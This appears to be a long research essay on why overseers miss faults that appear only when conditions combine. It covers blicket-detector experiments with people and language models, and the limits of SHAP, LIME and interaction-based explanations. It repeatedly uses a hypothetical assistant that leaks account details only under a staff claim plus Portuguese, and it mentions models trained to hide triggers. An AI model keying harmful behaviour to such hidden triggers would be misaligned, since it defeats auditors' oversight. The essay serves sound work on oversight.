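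Walker, Rett and Bonawitz (2020), in *Design Drives Discovery in Causal Learning*, compared the usual machine, where objects go on top, with one that had a transparent opening on each side. After AND training, 6 of 34 adults called D a blicket with the usual machine, and 15 of 34 did with the two-opening machine. None of another 34 adults who saw OR training on the two-opening machine chose D, so the openings did not simply make people name more objects.

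Walker and colleagues suggest that the openings brought the AND rule to mind. But a machine with two openings is more likely to need two objects, so the design may also have raised the rule's prior probability. Even with the two openings, 19 of the 34 adults did not choose D.

A cleaner way to separate the accounts is to compare two unfamiliar rules that are equally improbable, one of which is further from people's first guess. Herbst, Lucas and Buchsbaum (2017) made this comparison with 90 adults online in *Investigating the Explore/Exploit Trade-off in Adult Causal Inferences*. Participants watched 20 patterned blocks go onto a detector one at a time. The background color predicted whether the detector would light up for the first 15 blocks, and the last five broke that pattern. For one group, the true rule was complicated but kept the background color and added two smaller features, so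 people could reach it by improving their first guess in small steps. For the other group, the true rule was simpler (two small features had the same color), but finding it meant abandoning the background color.

The group whose rule was close to the first guess did better at choosing which of two blocks would work (p = 0.01). If adults miss unusual rules only because they think them improbable, the two groups should have done equally badly. When participants rated single blocks, the difference was smaller, 7.5 against 4.6 on a scale from −24 to 24 (p = 0.06), and it came entirely from blocks that fitted the original color pattern. Both groups did equally badly on blocks that broke the pattern, so probably few people found either rule. The experiment gives a little support to the idea of a narrow search.

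Both accounts are probably partly true, but they lead to different advice. People who find AND rules improbable need more evidence, while people who haven't thought of them may only need someone to mention the possibility, which an overseer's employer could easily do.

### Running tests and watching them

In all the experiments that compared children with adults, someone other than the participants chose the tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked whether adults do better when they choose their own. They recruited 306 adults online and showed each one four objects and a "nexiom machine", which worked like a blicket detector but had a name participants would not know. The machine followed an AND rule for half of the participants and an OR rule for the other half.

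One group of 102 people, the active explorers, could test any combination and stop when they liked. Each person in a second group of 102, the passive observers, watched one active explorer's tests and their results. The remaining 102 people proposed their own tests but saw the outcomes of an explorer's tests instead. Everyone then said which objects were nexioms. The researchers described the AND and OR rules only after testing had ended, and then asked people to choose between them. The results under the AND rule were as follows.

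| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Passive observers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Each observer saw exactly what one explorer saw, but about 35 of the 51 explorers identified the right objects, compared with about 23 of the 51 observers. With groups of this size, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in choosing the rule (42 explorers against 35 observers) could be due to chance. Explorers may have learned more because each test answered a question they had at that moment, or because people pay closer attention when they have something to do.

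The proposers did worst, and their score for choosing the rule was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests is not enough unless people also see the results of those tests. But the proposers had a harder task than the observers because they had to keep their own proposals separate from someone else's results. Anyone who confused the two would have learned from wrong data. The low score may be due as much to that confusion as to the lack of feedback on their own tests.

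The observers' results may also help explain why adults fail. About 69% of the observers chose the AND rule when the researchers offered it as one of two options, whereas only a quarter of the adults in the 2014 experiment applied it unprompted. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the difference in results is what we would expect if many adults can accept an AND rule once someone names it.

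The explorers still had difficulty with AND rules even though they chose their own tests. They got both the rule and the objects right in 34 of 51 AND cases, compared with 48 of 51 OR cases. About half of the 17 who failed chose the right rule but the wrong objects, so they knew that a combination mattered but not which one.

Explorers also ran more tests under the AND rule than under the OR rule, 9.6 on average against 6.4. The 34 who succeeded under the AND rule averaged 11.2, which implies that the 17 who failed stopped after about six, roughly the number used under the OR rule. Perhaps they stopped when they had run as many tests as would normally be enough, or perhaps they were less careful in general.

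People need the extra tests because of how they search. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the causes. Under an OR rule, someone who tries each object alone sees 1 and 2 work and 3 and 4 fail, which identifies both the causes and the rule in four tests. Under an AND rule, the same four tests all fail and leave every pair, every trio and the full set of four possible. There are six pairs, and someone who tries them in random order will need three or four more tests on average to find the right one. A success with more than one object is also ambiguous at first. If someone starts by testing objects 1 and 2 together and the machine turns on, either object alone might be responsible.

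But AND rules are not inherently harder to learn than OR rules. A person who started with all four objects on the machine and removed each in turn, putting it back before removing the next, would see the machine fail without object 1 or object 2 but keep working without object 3 or object 4. Those four results identify the AND rule and both causes. The same strategy reveals almost nothing about an OR rule, because the machine stays on whichever object is removed. People tend to start by testing single objects, which suits OR rules but not AND rules.

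GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, confirmed this with a program that always picks the test with the highest expected information gain. With eight objects, the program needed an average of 12.7 steps under the AND rule and 14.6 under the OR rule. Each step added or removed one object.

Removing conditions one at a time works for an auditor only if they already have a failure to start from. If they have a transcript in which the customer-service assistant gave out account details, they can remove the staff claim or change the language, and see that either change makes the fault disappear. Without such a transcript, they can't begin with every condition present, because a message can't be wholly in English and wholly in Portuguese. They have to build up combinations, as the explorers did, using tests that vary several conditions together.

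An overseer who reads a fixed report is in a similar position to the passive observers, but may see less of the evidence. The observers saw every test, while the writer of a report may leave out tests in which nothing happened, which are the ones that rule out single causes. If Samiei and colleagues' result carries over, an overseer who can query the model should be better at finding a combined cause than one who reads about the same queries afterwards.

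Weaker evidence suggests that the choice of tests also matters for people who only watch. *Observing child-led exploration improves parents' causal inferences* (Choi, Grados and Bonawitz, 2019) studied 72 parents and their children after AND training. Parents who watched their child run the tests were more likely to use several objects to turn on the machine than parents who ran the tests while the child watched. In an online follow-up, adults watched videos of a child repeating tests that earlier participants had chosen. Of the adults who saw tests that children had chosen on their own, 67% used several objects, compared with 38% of those who saw tests that parents had chosen. However, a laboratory version with 48 students, which used a slightly different comparison, found no reliable difference.

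The parents in Choi and colleagues' study gained no clear advantage from running tests themselves, which seems to contradict the 2026 study. They probably gained none because they had only four tests and one object was stuck to the machine throughout, so no choice of tests could have identified the rule. Access to a system helps when the available tests can answer the question and there is time to run enough of them.

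### Language models as overseers

The same question applies to language models, because companies also use them to check other models. GX-Chen and colleagues turned the blicket task into a text game and tested models available in the spring of 2025, including GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and several smaller open ones. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. The model could take up to 32 actions, adding or removing one object at a time, and then had to identify the blickets.

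The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under AND rules than under OR rules. The gap appeared across model families, sizes and styles of prompt. Poor testing was part of the cause, because every model's answers about AND rules improved when it received the ideal program's tests instead of a language model's. But GPT-4o still did worse on AND than on OR with the ideal tests. One of its wrong answers included the false claim that the machine had come on with a single object, which would fit an OR rule. In a text version of the 2014 experiment, most models resembled adults more than four-year-olds.

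More reasoning did not reliably help. In the AND cases with eight objects, versions of o3-mini and o4-mini (reasoning models from OpenAI) that were allowed more reasoning eliminated hypotheses more slowly than versions allowed less. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may amplify the models' existing preference for OR, though they did not test this explanation.

They found a remedy in which the model proposes many possible rules before testing anything, and the procedure discards duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then chooses actions that would eliminate as many rules as possible, crosses off those that the results contradict, and repeats. With enough distinct rules on the list, the models did as well on AND as on OR. Rett and colleagues' account would predict that this works because writing the rules down ensures that each one is considered.

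Samiei and colleagues tested newer models on their four-object task. They counted a case as solved only if the model found both the rule and the exact objects.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
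| Adults who ran their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that it scored below the "top" human participants, but they defined those participants as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. The 24 cases were six arrangements of the objects, each run four times, so they provide less evidence than 24 different arrangements would. Still, the differences between models are large. DeepSeek-reasoner solved every OR problem but only a third of the AND problems, so anyone who screened it as a potential auditor with single-cause faults would have thought it made no mistakes.

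*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models ran tests they expected to fail, based on their current guess, rather than tests they expected to succeed. On a blicket task with AND, OR and XOR rules, models that ran more tests they expected to fail solved more cases. Telling models to make each new test the opposite of the previous one in some respect raised the success of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 57% to 86% when it reasoned before answering, but lowered it from 64% to 56% when it did not. Models that learned this habit on a number puzzle also improved somewhat on the blicket task without the instruction.

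These scores combine all three rules, so they don't show whether the instruction narrows the gap between AND and OR. It may not, because a model that wrongly guesses that object A is enough can discover its mistake by testing A alone, which is the test that would succeed if the guess were right.

The newest model in these studies is GPT-5, released in August 2025. The OR bias was clear in the models of early 2025, but it had almost disappeared in the best model of that summer on tasks with four objects. Leading models are much stronger now, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to how they would perform. Smaller and cheaper models are a greater concern, because a company that wants to check millions of conversations has a reason to use them.

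### From four objects to a large model

Four objects form only six pairs, so a participant could test them all in a few minutes. About a third of the active explorers still failed, although they had unlimited tests, immediate results and a machine that never varied. This is good evidence that many adults find AND rules hard even in favorable conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how many conditional failures auditors miss.

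Several differences would make an audit harder. The participants knew which four objects to consider, while an auditor first has to think of the staff claim and the language as possible causes. A language model can also respond differently each time it gets the same message, so one harmless answer doesn't rule out a combination. Listing every rule would be harder too, because N possible causes and two kinds of rule give 2^(N+1) hypotheses, which is 32 for four objects, 512 for eight and over two million for twenty conditions. With that many, an auditor would need some way to choose which hypotheses to list, and the same bias could affect the choice.

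Other differences favor the auditor. The participants were students and online volunteers with no training in finding faults, and most had no reason to suspect a combined cause. Auditors can write programs to run thousands of tests, and many know that a model may misbehave only when a trigger is present. Auditors who start out suspecting a trigger have already thought of the AND rule and may show little of the participants' tendency to assume an OR rule, though they would still have to find the right pair of causes.

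## What the mathematics of additive explanations leaves out

The people in these experiments had to work out from examples how causes combine. An overseer who reads an explanation is instead given an answer, usually a list with one number per feature. Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, produce such lists, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out which differences between models the lists omit.

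### From one output to one number per feature

SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For a model, the members are the input features and the winnings are the output. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present and baseline values stand in for the rest. To compute Shapley values, start from the baseline, add the features one at a time, and record how much the output changes as each one arrives. Then do the same for every possible order and average the results. For a model with d features, the value for feature i is

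φi = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, so

φ1 = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)].

If a model is additive, a feature changes the output by the same amount whatever order the features are added in. Otherwise the amount depends on the order, sometimes a great deal. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a model to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It predicted a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. When they added his sex, then his class, then his age, second class lowered the chance by 7 percentage points and his age raised it by 81. When they added age before class, age raised the chance by 27 points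 and second class raised it by 48. Most second-class passengers were adults, so being in second class slightly lowers the predicted chance when age is unknown, but for a small child it raises the chance greatly compared with third class. SHAP averaged over all the orders and gave second class a score of +24 points, which hides the change of sign.

LIME also gives each feature a score. It makes many altered copies of the input by removing features at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the scores. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and a penalty usually keeps the formula short. For the boy on the Titanic, LIME gave his age a negative score and his sex a positive one, while SHAP gave the opposite signs. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that interactions may explain the disagreement, though the two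 methods also differ in how they choose and weight the cases they compare him with.

The methods are closely related. Sarpong and Commey explain that KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, also fits a linear formula to altered copies, with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The formula has to match the model exactly when every feature is absent and when every feature is present. All of its error therefore occurs in the cases in between, where only some features are present.

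### Different rules with the same scores

In these examples, two features are both present, and each has a baseline of zero. Here are their Shapley values under four simple rules, and what happens when one feature is removed.

| Rule | Output with both | Shapley values | Output after removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| Average | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
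| XOR | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |

With AND, either feature adds 0 to the output if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. With OR, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score, the average over the two orders, is one half in both cases. With XOR, it adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its score is 0, even though removing either feature flips the output.

In every row, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. This property, called completeness, makes a list of Shapley values a correct account of the prediction. Readers go wrong when they use the same numbers to predict a change. Someone who sees (1/2, 1/2) may expect removing one feature to halve the output. That estimate of the output is right for the average, too high for AND and too low for OR.

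With two features, the scores φ1 and φ2 sum to v(1, 2) − v(none), and their difference, φ1 − φ2, is v(1) − v(2). The list of scores therefore fixes the difference between the two single-feature outputs but not their level. Any model with v(none) = 0, v(1, 2) = 1 and v(1) = v(2) = t gets the scores (1/2, 1/2), whatever the value of t. The model is AND when t = 0, the average when t = 1/2, and OR when t = 1. The list leaves out more as the number of features grows, because a model with twenty features has over a million outputs to summarize and the list has only twenty numbers.

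Even specialists can slip from one reading to the other. Sarpong and Commey warn against claims of the form "increasing this feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score", but they also write in the same survey that one standard version of Shapley values shows how the prediction would change "if I forced feature i to take its baseline value". This is true for an additive model but not for the AND rule, where forcing one feature to its baseline changes the output by 1 but the feature's Shapley value is 1/2. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the effect of changing one input is only one of the quantities averaged to get a Shapley value.

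When an auditor examines a failing conversation with the customer-service assistant, the staff claim and Portuguese each get a score of one half. An auditor who reads these scores as separate effects might expect an ordinary request in Portuguese to be half as risky as the failing conversation, when it carries no risk. This is the reverse of the mistake people make when they add the separate effects and underestimate the risk of the combination.

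Explanations of harmless conversations reveal less. If the sender claims to be staff but writes in English, and the baseline is an ordinary English message, the staff claim and the language both score 0. SHAP often averages over a set of comparison messages instead of a single baseline, but that helps very little when the conditions are rare. If 1% of comparison messages claim to be from staff and, independently, 1% are in Portuguese, the staff claim in the English message scores about 0.005.

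LIME can partly separate the rules, depending on how quickly its weights fall as copies get further from the original. If all four combinations count equally, its coefficients are the same as the Shapley values in the table. If the weight halves with each feature removed, each feature's coefficient is 2/3 for AND, still 1/2 for the average, and 1/3 for OR. As the weights fall faster, the coefficients approach the effect of removing one feature from the original, which is 1 for AND, 1/2 for the average and 0 for OR. But a reader who sees 2/3 can't tell whether it comes from an AND rule or from an additive model with larger weights.

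The attributions also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), which is the AND rule for inputs of 0 and 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients (a method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input) gives (1/2, 1/2). With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), attributing the whole change to the second input. For the assistant, that baseline would be a staff claim in English, and the explanation would show what difference Portuguese makes given a staff claim. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) similarly chooses the comparison cases so that Shapley values have a counterfactual reading, and adds a direction of change for each feature. A well-chosen comparison can make one contrast clear, but the reader has to know which contrast to ask for.

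### Small changes and distant comparisons

A more general result limits what a reader can learn from any complete list of scores about the effect of changing an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear means that for an additive model each feature gets the score it would get on its own. In the paper's setup, a user sees only the scores and must decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when one feature changes a little, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls".

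They prove that if the possible models include enough simple piecewise-linear functions, as is true of neural networks, the user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behavior near the input and any chosen score by adjusting the model's behavior far from the input. So two models can respond to the change in opposite ways and get the same score.

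This guarantee concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested how well the methods could tell, for neural networks on eight standard datasets, whether a modest increase in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and methods based on the model's local slope could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

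This failure doesn't require interactions, since some of the researchers' own illustrations have a single input. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and so gets a score of +2, which might tempt them to raise x further. But 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would lower the output. The score correctly compares the person with the average, but the person wanted to know the effect of a small change in x.

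The theorem supports a broad warning about using scores to predict changes, and the four rules in the table show how interactions add to the problem. When the model has a curved response to a single input, the score still gives the right answer for a return to the baseline, but with an interaction it can be wrong about that too. Once a user can state the change that matters, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making that change and running the model again, as many times as needed.

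### How much of an AND rule a sum can capture

A better sum than the ones SHAP and LIME build might capture most of an AND rule. The best possible sum is easy to calculate in a simple case, where n conditions each hold in half of all cases, independently of one another, and the output is 1 when all of them hold and 0 otherwise.

1. The output is 1 with probability 1/2^n, so its variance is (1/2^n)(1 − 1/2^n).
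2. With independent conditions, the best additive formula gives each condition a weight equal to the difference in average output between cases with it and cases without it. With the condition, the other n − 1 must also hold, which happens with probability 1/2^(n−1). Without it, the output is always 0. The weight is therefore 1/2^(n−1).
3. A yes-or-no condition that holds half the time has a variance of 1/4. Each term contributes a quarter of its squared weight, which is 1/2^(2n), and together the n terms contribute n/2^(2n).
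4. Dividing the contribution of the terms by the total variance gives the share that the formula explains, n/(2^n − 1).

| Conditions | Share of variance explained | Formula's output when all conditions hold (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 (67%) | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3/7 (43%) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5/31 (16%) | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10/1023 (1%) | 0.01 |

So the best sum describes a two-way AND fairly well but a five-way AND badly. The last column follows because the formula starts from the average output, 1/2^n, and adds another 1/2^n for each condition that holds.

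The shares fall when the conditions are rare, as they did for the judge who followed an AND rule. If each condition holds in a fraction p of cases, the same steps give a share of n·p^(n−1)·(1 − p)/(1 − p^n). When each condition holds in one case out of ten, the share is 18% with two conditions and under 3% with three. Conditional failures in deployed models often involve rare conditions, so these lower figures are probably closer to what an auditor would face.

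An additive summary can explain little of the variance and still have a very small average error. If a model fails in only one of the 32 equally likely combinations of five yes-or-no conditions, a summary that always predicts 0 (no failure) is right in the other 31. Someone who checks an additive summary by its average error could judge it excellent and miss that it leaves out the only case in which the model fails.

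### Giving combinations their own numbers

An obvious remedy is to score sets of features as well as single ones. Game theorists have a complete way of doing this, called Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, present the same quantity under its mathematical name, the Möbius transform. The dividend of a set S is

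m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. In other words, take the output with S present and subtract the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. For two features, the pair's dividend is the second difference.

| Rule | Dividend of each feature | Dividend of the pair | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
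| Average | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The four rules have different dividends, and no information is lost, because adding the dividends of every set inside T gives back v(T). Any model whose features are either present or absent is a weighted sum of AND rules, one for each set of features, and the dividends are the weights. The Shapley value splits each weight equally among the features in its set and adds up each feature's shares, as the last column shows. A reader can't tell from that total how much is the feature's own effect and how much comes from joint effects.

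The number of dividends grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, each with its own dividend, and computing them all requires running the model on every combination. Depending on the rule, many dividends may be zero, which leaves a short list. A ten-way AND has one non-zero dividend, while a ten-way OR has 1,023, all of them 1 or −1, even though the rule can be described in a sentence. Dividends therefore suit faults that appear only when several conditions hold, but they make redundancy look complicated.

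Interaction indices limit how many numbers they produce by scoring only small sets of features. For twenty features, singles and pairs give 210 numbers, and adding triples brings the total to 1,350. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction to the shapiq software package for computing these indices, uses a model of California house prices as its example. For a house near San Francisco with a predicted price of $454,000, ordinary Shapley values give both longitude and latitude a positive score. When the index also scores pairs, latitude's own contribution nearly vanishes and reappears as an interaction with longitude, which makes sense because latitude alone doesn't locate a city. The developers warn that scoring larger sets reveals more but makes the explanation harder to interpret, because there are many more values.

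An explanation that stops at pairs leaves out interactions among three or more features, so a reader who takes its scores at face value can make the same kind of mistake as before. One common choice, the Shapley-Taylor index, gives each feature its own dividend and gives each pair an average of its second differences across different settings of the other features. Suppose the assistant fails only when a staff claim, Portuguese and a very long conversation occur together. The second difference for staff claim and Portuguese is then 0 in short conversations and 1 in long ones. The index weights these by 2/3 and 1/3, so this pair scores 1/3, as do the other two. A different model, which adds 1/3 to the risk for each pair of conditions present, would get exactly the same scores. Yet when two of the three conditions are present, that model's risk is 1/3, while the assistant's is 0.

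Baniecki and colleagues instead propose splitting each feature's score into a part that belongs to the feature alone and a part for its interaction with each of the other features. Their example is x1 + x1·x2². At the input (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. The breakdown shows that the first feature has an effect of 1 by itself, the second has none, and each gets 0.5 from their interaction. Readers still get the familiar list of scores, and can also see which scores would change if another feature changed. Like other methods that stop at pairs, this one has to assign interactions among three or more features to pairs.

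Archipelago, the method from Tsang and colleagues, sorts features into groups instead. Its detector finds interacting pairs by computing second differences in two settings. The method then merges overlapping pairs, so {1, 2} and {2, 3} become the group {1, 2, 3}. Each group gets one score, which is the output when only that group is present minus the baseline output. With twenty features, detection takes about 420 runs of the model, compared with over a million to compute all the dividends. Starting from a failing input, Archipelago can find an AND rule of any size, because removing any two of the rule's conditions produces a non-zero second difference.

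Tsang and colleagues score a group by its total effect because a second difference can have a misleading sign. In the phrase "bad terrible awful horrible movie", "bad" and "awful" partly duplicate each other, so their second difference is positive even though together they make the review more negative. Archipelago gives the pair a negative score, which is easier to understand for a reader who wants to know whether the words make the review more positive or more negative.

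For the four rules, though, Archipelago scores the pair 1 under both AND and OR. The reader can tell that the two features belong together, which distinguishes both rules from the average, but not whether one feature would be enough. The method also assumes that large interactions don't depend on a mixture of present and absent features. It would miss a fault that required three of the input's features to be present and three others to be missing, because none of its tests would trigger the fault. Tsang and colleagues consider such mixtures unlikely, which seems reasonable for ordinary film reviews but less safe for a model trained to hide a trigger.

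### Shares of a joint effect

These methods all try to describe joint effects more accurately, but an older argument questions whether it makes sense to divide a joint effect at all. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made it in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), against attempts to say how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. In his example, if two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But when one man only prepares mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing how much mortar and how much brick went into the wall says nothing sensible about each man's share. Lewontin argues that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign each one a quantity of the result.

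Shapley values assign quantities to the two workers. If neither could build any wall alone, each gets half. This is a reasonable way to divide their pay, because the work needed both of them equally. But the half comes from the rule for dividing and doesn't measure anything about the wall. The effect of removing each worker is well defined, but these effects don't behave like shares. Removing either worker means losing the whole wall, so the two effects add up to two walls. Under an OR rule, where either worker could have built the wall alone, they add up to zero.

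Scientists often avoid the problem by dividing up the variation across a population rather than a single result. Lewontin objects that the shares depend on which population they study. Suppose 90% of messages to the assistant claim to be from staff, 10% are in Portuguese, and the two are independent. Analysis of variance attributes 89% of the variation in failures to Portuguese, 1% to the staff claim and 10% to their interaction. If the two message percentages are swapped, the staff claim gets the 89%, even though the assistant still follows the same rule.

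Shapley values have a similar weakness, because they can change with how analysts count features. Kumar and colleagues show that recording the same information twice changes the other features' scores in the version of the method that predicts missing features from the known ones. Suppose the assistant's data include both the message's language and a language setting that always matches it. If failures are rare in the comparison messages, the staff claim's score rises from about 1/2 to about 2/3, and the two language features get about 1/6 each.

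Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the distinction between effects and measurable factors. The bricks and mortar example is open to this objection, since a volume of mortar is an amount of material, not an effect on the wall. The philosopher Robert Northcott agrees with Lewontin that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength, but holds that a better definition can cover both single events with interacting causes and variation across a population. These replies leave room for measuring a cause's strength when causes interact, but they don't provide shares that also predict what happens when a cause is removed. The table of four rules shows that no method whose scores must add up to the total can provide such shares for interacting causes.

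### When an additive summary is good enough

Additive summaries have advantages. They can replace a million dividends with twenty numbers, which fit on a screen. Kumar and colleagues show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is exactly what most people would expect, its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average.

The summaries also become less accurate only gradually as interactions get stronger. With two features, the Shapley value of each is its own dividend plus half the pair's dividend. The pair's dividend is the second difference, so someone who uses the scores to predict the output after removing one feature will be wrong by exactly half that difference. How strong interactions are in real models has to be found by measuring it.

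It also makes the choice of scale matter in practice. In the earlier example, where two features each add 2 to the log-odds, each gets a score of 2 on that scale, and subtracting scores correctly predicts the output when features are removed. On the probability scale, the output with both features is 0.73 and each gets a score of 0.34, so a reader would predict 0.39 after removing one, when the true output is 0.27. The prediction is wrong because the model is additive in log-odds but the scores are in probabilities.

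Additive summaries are sometimes poor because of the method used to build them, not because of the model. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained additive models to imitate neural networks on five tabular datasets, letting each feature's contribution follow a curve. On a loan-scoring task, the typical gap between the network's score and the imitation was about 1.7 points, compared with 4.8 for a global summary built from SHAP values. The additive models matched the networks better than the SHAP summaries on all five datasets, though only slightly on some. An additive model can therefore capture part of what a SHAP summary misses. Any error left by the best possible additive model is due entirely to interactions, but the paper's average errors don't show whether it is spread thinly over many cases or concentrated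 in a few.

Readers can check an additive list against the model by measuring its infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey include among the standard measures. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict when someone alters the input and the change that actually occurs. If the alteration removes one of two features, infidelity is 0 for the average rule, 1/4 for AND, 1/4 for OR and 1 for XOR. These results distinguish all three interacting rules from the average rule, but they don't distinguish AND from OR. They also depend on the alterations, since all four rules score 0 if every test removes both features at once. Checking whether the scores add up to the output can't reveal interactions, because Shapley values pass that test by construction.

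Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes attributions should also report ten things. Their list includes the exact output that the scores explain (probability or log-odds, for instance), what counts as a feature, the baseline, how the method treats missing features, at least one measure of faithfulness such as infidelity, and the known ways the method can fail. These details would help a reader work out what the scores measure. None of the ten items covers interactions directly, and a researcher could complete the checklist for the AND rule with a faithfulness measure that misses the problem. Adding the largest error the scores make when someone removes a single feature would fill this gap. For the assistant's failing conversation, that error would be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

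## Measurements of how much input features interact in trained models

An additive reading does little harm when interactions are small, because the error it causes shrinks with the second difference. Researchers have measured interactions in models of tabular data and in language models, but they used different measures, and the choice of measure strongly affects the result.

### Interaction shares in tabular models

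Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares the case to be explained with background cases drawn from the training data. For each feature and each background case, the method runs the model four times:

1. on the case itself
2. on the case with the feature's value taken from the background case
3. on the background case with the feature's value taken from the case
4. on the background case itself

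Run 3 minus run 4 gives the feature's standalone effect. Run 1 minus run 2 gives its effect in context. Subtracting the standalone effect from the in-context effect gives the interaction effect, which is the second difference between the feature and all the other features taken together.

In a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict medical insurance charges, smoking on its own added about $18,800 to a smoker's predicted charge. For smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, the interaction added about $7,200, and for other smokers it subtracted about $8,800. The total effect of smoking was therefore about $26,000 for the first group and $10,000 for the second, so applying the standalone effect to every smoker would be wrong by thousands of dollars for both groups.

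Oh trained six kinds of model on each of six datasets and explained each model's predictions for ten test cases. Interactions made up 42% to 79% of the explained effect.

| Dataset | Output | Columns | Interaction share | Activation rate | Active columns per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | probability | 81 | 58–69% | 0.10–0.11 | 8–9 |
| Bank marketing | probability | 34 | 52–79% | 0.26–0.30 | 9–10 |
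| Diabetes | probability | 21 | 57–74% | 0.43–0.46 | 9–10 |
| California house prices | price | 8 | 52–65% | 0.78–0.90 | 6–7 |
| Bike rentals | number of rentals | 29 | 43–54% | 0.28–0.32 | 8–9 |
| Ames house prices | price | 226 | 42–66% | 0.07–0.17 | 17–39 |

The activation rate is roughly how often a feature has an active interaction, though the paper doesn't define "active". It varies far more than the share, probably mostly because of how the data are encoded. In the Adult data, a category such as occupation becomes a separate yes-or-no column for each value. Each person has a 0 in most of these columns, and so do most background cases. Swapping one 0 for another changes nothing, so no interaction can appear. The California data have only eight columns, all numerical, and two of them are latitude and longitude. The table's last column multiplies each rate by the number of columns in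 the data, which gives a similar number of active columns for every dataset except Ames.

The share itself needs more caution because Oh calculates its two components differently. It is the average size of the interaction effect divided by the sum of that size and the average size of the standalone effect. For the standalone effect, Oh averages over the background cases before dropping the sign, so positive and negative values can cancel. For the interaction effect, Oh drops the sign first, so nothing cancels. Suppose a feature's standalone effect is 3 against one background case and 1 against another, while its in-context effect is 2 both times. The context makes no difference on average, but the share is 33%.

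Oh's own tests suggest that this inflates the figures. The output of a tree-based model changes in steps, so a comparison with a single background case can show an interaction even for a feature that acts additively. When Oh used a majority vote of single comparisons to classify how features acted (for example, on their own or amplified by the context), the classifications were correct only 42% to 52% of the time. Averaging the effects first and ignoring very small ones raised accuracy to 95%, but the interaction share still uses the single comparisons.

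The scale matters even more. For classification, Oh measures effects on the probability of the predicted class. The earlier example model, which starts at log-odds of −3 and adds 2 for each of two inputs, has no interaction in log-odds. In probabilities, with "neither input" as the background case, each input has a standalone effect of 0.22 and an interaction effect of 0.24, so the interaction share is 52%. A model that only adds up evidence can therefore score within the range that Oh found. Oh's figures show that features often have different effects in different contexts, but they don't show that the models compute mainly with combinations.

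### An older benchmark and its false alarms

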